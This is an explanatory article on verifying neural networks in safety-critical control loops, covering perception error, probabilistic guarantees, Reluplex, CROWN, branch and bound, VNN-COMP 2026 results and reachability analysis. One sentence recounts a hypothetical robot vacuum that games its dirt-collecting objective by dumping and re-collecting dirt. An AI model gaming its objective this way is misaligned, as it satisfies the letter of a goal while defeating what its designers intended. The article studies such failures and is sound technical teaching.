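# Verification and control methods for guaranteeing the safety of AI in safety-critical systems

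## The control loop and what a safety guarantee says

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or wreck property, such as an aircraft, a car, an industrial robot or a chemical plant. Many of these systems now contain components that engineers trained on data instead of programming by hand. The most common is a neural network that turns camera images into positions and distances. Testing finds some of the faults in these components, but no practical number of test drives covers every mix of road, weather and traffic. Verification and control methods aim to provide a stronger guarantee that the whole system will stay safe under stated assumptions. Some prove this before the system enters service. Others override dangerous commands while the system runs, or design the controller to allow for sensor error.

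*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is named after the wider class of artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. This feedback makes their safety hard to establish one component at a time.

### The parts of the loop

Suppose a car is approaching a lorry that has broken down in its lane. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the car, including its mass, tyres and motion along the road. *Sensors*, here a camera, produce raw signals. The *perception module* turns those signals into estimates of a few quantities, such as the distance to the lorry. The *controller* uses the estimates to compute a command, and the *actuators* (brakes and engine) turn the command into force. The force changes the car's motion, which changes the next image. Engineers call this cycle the *closed loop*.

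Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write such a loop as a single equation. With p for the perception module, g for the controller and f for the plant and its actuators, it reads

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(p(xₜ, e))).

Here xₜ is the *state*, the numbers that describe the plant at step t, and e stands for conditions such as light, rain and fog. From the inside out, the true state and these conditions determine an estimate, the estimate determines a command, and the command moves the plant to its next state. Most of the difficulty comes from e. The paper's example is a cruise controller that relies on two neural networks, one to detect vehicles and one to find the lane. The errors of these networks can grow in simulated rain and fog, and in one scene the detector missed a nearby vehicle.

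A second way to write the loop makes it easier to reason about. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the perception module's output as the true value plus an error. For the car, the estimated distance is d + w, where d is the real distance and w is the error. It is then enough to know how large w can get, without modelling how a lorry in fog produces a particular pattern of pixels.

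The loop also carries an error in one component into later inputs. If the module overestimates the distance, the car brakes late, and the camera then takes pictures from places it would not otherwise have reached. Error rates that engineers measured with one controller may therefore not hold with another. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) describe how a new control policy changes how often the system visits each state, even if the perception module behaves the same in any given state. For the same reason, Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, separate research that checks only a network's outputs from research that checks the states of the plant the network steers, which requires analyzing the plant's physics as well as the network.

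### Why a learned component resists ordinary checking

Aviation has a mature process for checking software. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the lines of code that implement it, and run tests until they have exercised the whole structure of the program. For the most critical software, the tests must produce every possible outcome of every decision in the code and of every condition within those decisions. This process reveals lines that no requirement explains and branches that no test reaches.

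In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neither check works for neural networks. A network's behaviour lies in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and no reader can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. A reviewer can judge whether the line "if the distance is below the stopping distance, brake" is right, but the network that supplies the distance has no similar line to review for how it handles lorries in fog. Test coverage also becomes meaningless, because every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test case can reach 100%. Cofer (2023) adds that such coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of training data.

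A deeper obstacle is that nobody can state exactly what a correct perception module would output for every image, because nobody can define "lorry" in terms of pixels. Miao and colleagues point out that much of ordinary engineering depends on such requirements, including unit tests, modular design, and any argument that combines guarantees about parts into a guarantee about the whole.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not initially accept machine-learned items at the two most demanding assurance levels. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

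### State, specification and safe set

Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole loop. In the braking example, the state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Here, it is that the car never hits the obstacle. The *horizon* is how long this must hold, for instance one minute.

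Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it then needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. The margin

h = d − v²/10

is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the car needs 40 m, and at 30 m/s it needs 90 m. The *safe set* consists of all states with h of at least 0. It is smaller than the set of states in which no collision has happened yet. A car 10 m from the lorry at 20 m/s has hit nothing so far, but its margin is −30 m and no controller can save it.

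While the car holds its speed v, the margin h shrinks by v metres every second. Under full braking h stays constant, because each metre the car travels also takes a metre off its stopping distance. A controller that always brakes in time therefore keeps the state inside the safe set permanently, a property called forward invariance. When the controller decides ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between decisions. If the margin is below 2 m and the controller does not brake, the margin can be negative by the next decision.

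All of this assumes that the controller has the correct value of d. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the true distance is 38 m, but the perception module outputs 45 m. The controller then computes a margin of 5 m when the real margin is −2 m, so the car does not brake.

### The form of a guarantee

Proofs about such systems build on two older fields. Software verification produced seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Control theory produced methods for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it learns about the system it controls. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) included both fields in a research agenda for AI. The paper first appeared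 in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

They endorsed control theory with a reservation, writing that work on adaptive control, on cyber-physical systems (computers coupled to physical processes) and on the verification of robots "is highly relevant but also faces the same difficulties". One difficulty is that a proof about ordinary software refers to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only partly at best. Learning is one way to deal with that ignorance, but the statistical bounds then available for learning mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even then required prohibitively large samples.

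Russell and colleagues also gave the general form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the car, φ might state that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², that the obstacle stands still and that the distance estimate is never more than 2 m off. The requirement ψ is that the car does not hit the obstacle.

A system with a flawless proof can still do harm in two ways. First, φ may be false. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, and if it starts braking at 40 m, it hits the lorry at about 46 km/h. Second, ψ may leave out something people care about. The agenda's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt and collects it again. Similarly, a car that never moves satisfies "do not hit the obstacle". Scarbro and Mangal saw this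 kind of failure when they tested filters that block doubtful actions in a simulated obstacle course. Compared with a simpler filter, their most rigorous one cut failures from 16% of runs to 6%, but raised the share of runs stuck with no permitted action from 52% to 80%.

Guarantees differ in how firmly ψ follows from φ. Under a *worst-case* guarantee, h stays at or above 0 at every step up to the horizon, from every starting state and under every condition that φ allows. This requires a hard limit on the perception error. As Geng and colleagues observe, obtaining such a limit may take strong assumptions, and the formal guarantee is lost if an analyst simply picks a number. For a network that sometimes misses a vehicle altogether, a valid hard limit may be too large to be useful.

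A *probabilistic* guarantee allows a failure probability δ:

P(h ≥ 0 at every step up to the horizon) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is taken over random variation in starting conditions and sensor errors. If δ is 1% and the horizon is one minute, the system leaves the safe set in at most about one in a hundred of many such minutes. This assumes that the starting conditions and sensor errors vary in the same way as those used to derive the figure, so a figure derived from summer driving may not hold in winter.

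Testers also have to estimate δ, which introduces a second probability that is easily confused with the first. Suppose a car completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore state with 95% *confidence* that the failure rate is below 1%. The 1% is a limit on the chance of failure in the next run, while the remaining 5% is the risk that the testers were lucky and the limit is wrong. Ten times as many clean runs would support a limit of 0.1% at the same confidence, although the car itself would be no safer.

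Scarbro and Mangal's main theorem states the confidence level separately from the probability of safety. With confidence at least λ over the random draw of the data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here β is a lower bound on the probability that an action that passes their filter is acceptable in the true state, and γ is a lower bound on the probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe set.

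### How small risks add up over time

The exponent H in that theorem weakens the guarantee with each additional step. In a benchmark where an aircraft taxis along a runway for 20 steps, γ was 1 and the strictest β the authors tried was 0.95, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. They acknowledge that over long horizons the bound can become uninformative even when the system does well in simulation.

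Many of the methods use a simpler tool, the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It holds however the events depend on one another. Suppose the perception error has a 1% probability of exceeding its allowance at each step, and the car takes ten steps a second. Over a minute, or 600 steps, the probabilities sum to 6, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the guarantee for k steps, each with failure probability α, as 1 − min{1, kα}. For the car, this reaches zero after 100 steps, or ten seconds. Over the four seconds the car needs to stop from 20 m/s, the guarantee is still 60%.

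Grouping the steps helps somewhat. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the union bound to consecutive blocks of steps, so the total risk grows at most linearly with time. If a 1% failure probability covered each second of driving, the bound on the failure probability over a minute would be 60%.

Working backwards, to keep the risk for the whole minute at 1%, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.01/600, or about 1.7 in 100,000. This requires a much larger allowance for error. If distance errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, an allowance of 2.3 m would keep the chance of a larger overestimate at 1%, but the stricter limit would require 4.15 m. Real perception errors may not follow a bell curve, in which case the allowance has to be estimated from data that include such rare errors.

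The union bound is more pessimistic when failures cluster. If the steps failed independently at 1% each, the probability of a minute without any failure would be only 0.2%, so the bound would be nearly correct. If all the failures instead fell in the same foggy 1% of minutes, the true risk for a minute would be 1%, the lowest it could be at that failure rate, and the bound would greatly overstate it. Substantial clustering is likely because consecutive camera images are very similar. A failure here also means only that an estimate fell outside its allowance, and one bad image rarely causes a crash.

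When a system predicts several steps ahead, its errors can become larger as well as more likely. In the same paper on invariant measures, the bound on the prediction error after j steps is q(1 + L + … + Lʲ⁻¹), where q is the bound for one step and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. If q is 10 cm and L is 1.1, the bound after ten steps is about 1.6 m.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids dividing the permitted risk among the steps. It combines the errors of a whole run into one score, using weights chosen on separate data, and bounds that score once, so a 99% bound covers all 600 steps together. A minute of driving then counts as one observation instead of 600, but the car needs about the same amount of testing. Testers need about 300 clean minutes, or five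 hours, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of minutes fail. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1.7 in 100,000 single steps fail, they need about 180,000 clean steps, which is also five hours, and they have to assume that each image is independent of the one before.

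## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region at once, unlike a set of tests. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the verification task using a *precondition*, which picks out a set of inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes acceptable outputs. A network f has the property if f(x) meets the postcondition for every input x that meets the precondition.

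Suppose a small network operates the car's brakes. It takes the estimated distance d and the speed v, and outputs a braking command b between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop and travels 2 m between decisions, so one reasonable property is:

if 0 ≤ d ≤ 42 and 20 ≤ v ≤ 30, then b ≥ 0.95.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a property or find a counterexample, which here would be a distance and speed within the region that make b less than 0.95. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Incomplete verifiers sometimes return "unknown".

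### Why exact answers are expensive

Most of these networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum s through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s). A unit is *active* when its sum is positive, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and *inactive* when its sum is negative, which ReLU replaces with 0.

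A network with one input and two such units is enough to show how the methods work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

For positive x, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. For negative x, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this from the weights alone.

The direct way is to go through the cases. If only the first unit is active, then y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both inactive, x must be 0, so y is 0. Within each case every unit is linear, so standard algorithms find the maximum quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

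Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no shortcut is likely to work for every network. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic logic problem. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃:

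1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The clause results add up to n, the number of clauses, exactly when the assignment satisfies them all, and more ReLUs exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. This problem is therefore NP-complete.

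### Constraint solving and mixed-integer programming

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU as another constraint, with separate input and output variables whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function.

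The paper demonstrates the method on the same two-unit network by looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which breaks the equation for the output, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That output no longer matches the unit's input, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and then x. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so its output correctly stays at 0. All constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any unit into cases.

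Reluplex proves a property by searching for counterexamples in this way until it has ruled them all out. In the experiments, it split a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times. Each split narrows the range of other units' inputs, which can determine whether those units are active. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Mixed-integer programming instead leaves the cases to general-purpose optimization software. Suppose a unit's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active, and four inequalities then fix its output z:

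z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z to equal s. If a is 0, the first and third force z to be 0. The software first allows a to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy, and then sets it to 0 and 1 separately where necessary. For the unit ReLU(x) in the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the last two inequalities are z ≤ a and z ≤ x + 1 − a. Adding them gives z ≤ (x + 1)/2 for any a. The faster methods described below also use this straight line above the ReLU.

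### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks did the same job in less than 3 MB. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

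Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the network advises the option with the lowest score. Each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network.

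Two of the researchers' ten properties state that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it checked. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

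For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" could never be the worst option when the other aircraft was far away and slow, failed in 35 of 36 networks. It failed because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may be a turn. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was at fault.

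General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered every one in at most 93 seconds. The commercial optimizer Gurobi answered three almost at once and timed out on the other five, where, according to its logs, it could not avoid splitting the problem into cases.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart when one follows several pieces of advice in a row also depends on how the aircraft move, which the next section covers.

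### Bounding the output without splitting

For larger networks, researchers turned to methods that bound the output without going through the cases. The bounds are an over-approximation, meaning that they contain every true output but may also include values the network never produces. If every value within the bounds meets the postcondition, the property holds. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

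*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The calculation is very fast and never excludes a possible output, but its upper bound of 2 is twice the true maximum. Reaching 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, which the method doesn't rule out because it ignores that both units depend on the same input.

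*Linear bound propagation* keeps that information by bounding each unit with straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It first finds the range, from l to u, of each unit's input. A unit whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative is *stable*, meaning always active or always inactive, and needs no approximation. If the range includes 0, CROWN places a line above the ReLU through its values at both ends of the range:

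ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The method bounds each ReLU with a line above it and a line through the origin below it. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper line where the unit pushes the output up and its lower line where the unit pushes the output down. This leaves a linear function of the network's inputs, and a simple formula gives its maximum over the region.

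With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines in the example are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When CROWN adds them, x cancels, which leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property without a single split.

The lines do not always fit so well. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) over the same interval equals 0 for negative x and −x for positive x, so its maximum is 0. Because the second unit is subtracted, the upper bound on the output uses that unit's lower line, which can be 2ax for any a between 0 and 1. The upper bound is then (x + 1)/2 − 2ax. With a = 0, its maximum is 1. The best choice, a = 1/4, lowers this to 0.5, which is still above the true maximum of 0.

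Accepting this loss lets CROWN handle much larger networks than Reluplex can. Zhang and colleagues computed a guaranteed bound for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also works with smooth activation functions, which don't divide into active and inactive cases.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* combines fast bounds with case-splitting. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier divides the problem in two, either by splitting the input region or by treating one unstable unit as active in one half and inactive in the other. It then bounds each half, discards any half where the property is proved, and divides the rest again.

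Splitting the input range of the original example at x = 0 makes even simple interval bounds exact. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, with the two units swapped. The split also makes it possible to bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) exactly, because this function equals −x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative.

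Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit is stable, the whole network is linear and the answer is exact. In the worst case, the verifier must still check 2ⁿ cases. In practice, a good bound near the top of the search can rule out a huge number of cases at once. The remaining cases are independent, so a graphics processor can check thousands in parallel.

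### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part. The organizers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit.

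A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unanswered problem earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organizers then rescaled the scores on each set so that the best tool received 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. The table gives the main-track results for eight of the tools.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
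| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. This was its sixth win in a row. The University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* reports the fourth, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the fifth, in a smaller field of seven tools.

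Vibecheck, a new tool, came second, solving 56 fewer problems than the winner and giving no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had an AI system write it over two months, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and mostly the model Claude Opus 4.8. It uses bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak is one of the competition's organizers.

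SuperSimple, a baseline for comparison, searches briefly for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. This was enough for 46% of the competition's problems, so those problems no longer require advanced methods.

The ACAS Xu problems have become routine. The competition now has 186 of them, with four of the properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. In the original work, some of these checks took days and others never finished.

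Image networks remain harder to verify. In one benchmark of networks that recognize German road signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but some checks still take too long to finish. Konstantin Kaulen built another set of problems from six image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time.

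Timeouts also make it hard to tell which classifiers are more robust. For example, two networks of different widths classify small photographs, and the property to prove is that the answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The narrower network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66.0%. The wider network classified 85.4% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the property for 60.3%, but 14.3% of its checks timed out, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network could therefore still be the more robust of the two.

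### How far to trust a verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition counted 1,135 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of them, and its developer traced much of the problem to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT correctly answered 963 of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, but 86 wrong or unsupported answers reduced its score for that set to zero.

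These figures may miss a more dangerous kind of error, in which a tool reports a proof of a property that is false. The organizers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have nothing to check when a tool reports a proof, so they count the answer as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox benefits from this rule. It evaluates the network at many points, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them earned full points.

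The same weakness makes one of the year's striking results hard to interpret. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The set's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

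Two other sets have answers that their designers know in advance. One turns 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. The other contains counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this second set, and NeuralSAT made eight of its errors there.

Some errors come from rounding. Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines that order the operations differently. A proof with little margin, such as a proof that y ≤ 1 when the output reaches 1, may not hold for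 the software in the vehicle.

Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but they acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". PyRAT takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that developers of safety-critical systems must prove the software implementation itself correct. They consider tools for checking ordinary software, which can analyze rounding and other details of the code.

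Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. In the two-unit example, x = 1.00001 gives y = 1.00001, which seems to refute y ≤ 1, but this x is outside the permitted inputs. With a tolerance, one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

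Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers compute the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the organizers do not treat this as evidence against other tools' proofs. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points in borderline cases, but a tool with a valid proof no longer loses points because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the standard software also rounds.

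A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the proof would list two cases: y = x when x is between 0 and 1, and y = −x when x is between −1 and 0. In both cases, this contradicts y > 1. The checker only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that the cases cover the whole interval and that each contradiction is real. A bug in the search would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee.

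Katz and colleagues named such proofs as future work in 2017. Several groups have since built verifiers that produce them, and Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is proof size, since Reluplex needed 1.5 million case splits for the first ACAS Xu property. Even a checked proof about real numbers would not establish what the network does in the vehicle, where its calculations are rounded.

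### Properties that nobody can write down

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. A camera image is a long list of brightness values. For images, verifiers mostly check *local robustness*, which starts from one labelled image x and requires the network to give the same label to every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

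This formula is precise and works with every method described above. The property "the network detects every pedestrian" cannot be written as such a formula, because nobody can define "pedestrian" or "lorry" in terms of pixels.

Local robustness is a much weaker requirement. If ε is 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a passing cloud or a pedestrian taking one step can change the image by more than the proof covers. Proofs for 10,000 test images cover only a tiny region around each one, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green. A proof with such a small ε doesn't cover even this change, because the pixel's value changes by far more than 2.

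Some of the competition's problem sets come closer to what engineers want to know. In one, the task is to prove that a small object detector still finds the same object after any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images, each only 52 pixels wide. Another allows the camera to move, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

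A third approach is to describe the images with a second neural network. In one set of problems, a generator produces pictures of the road with a vehicle ahead, based on the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the one given to the generator. This is almost exactly the property that the braking car needs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so if its training data contained no lorries in fog, they probably do not apply to one.

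## Proving that a controlled system stays safe over time

A proof about the braking network covers a single decision. In a five-second stop the car makes 50 decisions, and each one changes the distance and speed that the next one starts from. To prove that the car never hits the lorry, a verifier has to analyze the network together with the car's motion over the whole stop.

The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which works with the *reachable set*, the set of all states the closed loop can reach from given starting states. As the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, computing this set exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants and neural controllers. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation guaranteed to contain it.

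### Enclosing the motion step by step

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the controller and enclosing the plant's motion. For the braking car, the procedure looks like this:

1. Enclose the starting states. Suppose the distance d is between 50 and 51 m and the speed v is between 20 and 20.5 m/s.
2. Bound the network's commands over that whole set, using bound propagation. Suppose the braking command is between 0.9 and 1, so the car slows at 4.5 to 5 m/s².
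3. Enclose the car's motion until the next command. The command stays constant for 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels between 1.97 and 2.03 m. Afterwards d is between 47.97 and 49.03 m, and v is between 19.5 and 20.05 m/s.
4. Treat the result as the new set of starting states, and repeat until the horizon.

The verifier also checks that no enclosure touches the unsafe set, here all states with d at or below 0. The check must cover the moments between commands. If every enclosure passes, the car is safe up to the horizon. If one fails, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the car can never reach.

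The enclosure contains such states even after one step. For example, it includes a car at 47.97 m with a speed of 19.5 m/s. Only a car that started at 20.5 m/s and braked weakly could have come that close, and it would still be moving at about 20 m/s.

### How lost dependence inflates the enclosures

A smaller system shows how much damage these impossible combinations can do. Let the state be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let the controller output u = −x. The next state is

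x⁺ = x + 0.1u.

If the verifier stores only the ranges of x and u, both [−1, 1], it can only bound x⁺ between −1.1 and 1.1. But x⁺ can't reach 1.1, because x and u would both have to be 1, and u is −1 whenever x is 1. The true update is x⁺ = 0.9x, so the true set shrinks to [−0.9, 0.9]. The error compounds at every step, and after 50 steps the enclosure extends to ±117, while the true state is within about 0.005 of zero.

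One remedy is to keep the relation between x and u, as linear bound propagation does by bounding the command u with functions of the state x. If the bounds on u are −x − 0.05 and −x + 0.05, then x⁺ lies between 0.9x − 0.005 and 0.9x + 0.005, and the enclosure shrinks to ±0.905.

Another remedy is to split the starting set. For x between 0 and 1, u is between −1 and 0, so x⁺ is between −0.1 and 1. The other half is the mirror image, so the combined range is [−1, 1]. Splitting the set into ten equal pieces tightens the bound to ±0.92, and a hundred pieces tighten it to ±0.902. But the computed range for each piece still widens by 10% per step, so the verifier has to keep splitting over a long horizon.

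Splitting takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. Splitting each variable's range into ten pieces makes 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve, the number in a typical model of a quadrotor drone. Tools therefore have to choose carefully where to split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a verifier that estimates which split would tighten the final bound most. It can divide an enclosure partway through the run as well as at the start. On two test problems with 96 pieces each, splitting only the starting set left a final enclosure with 1.4 to 1.7 times the volume of the one CLIPPER produced.

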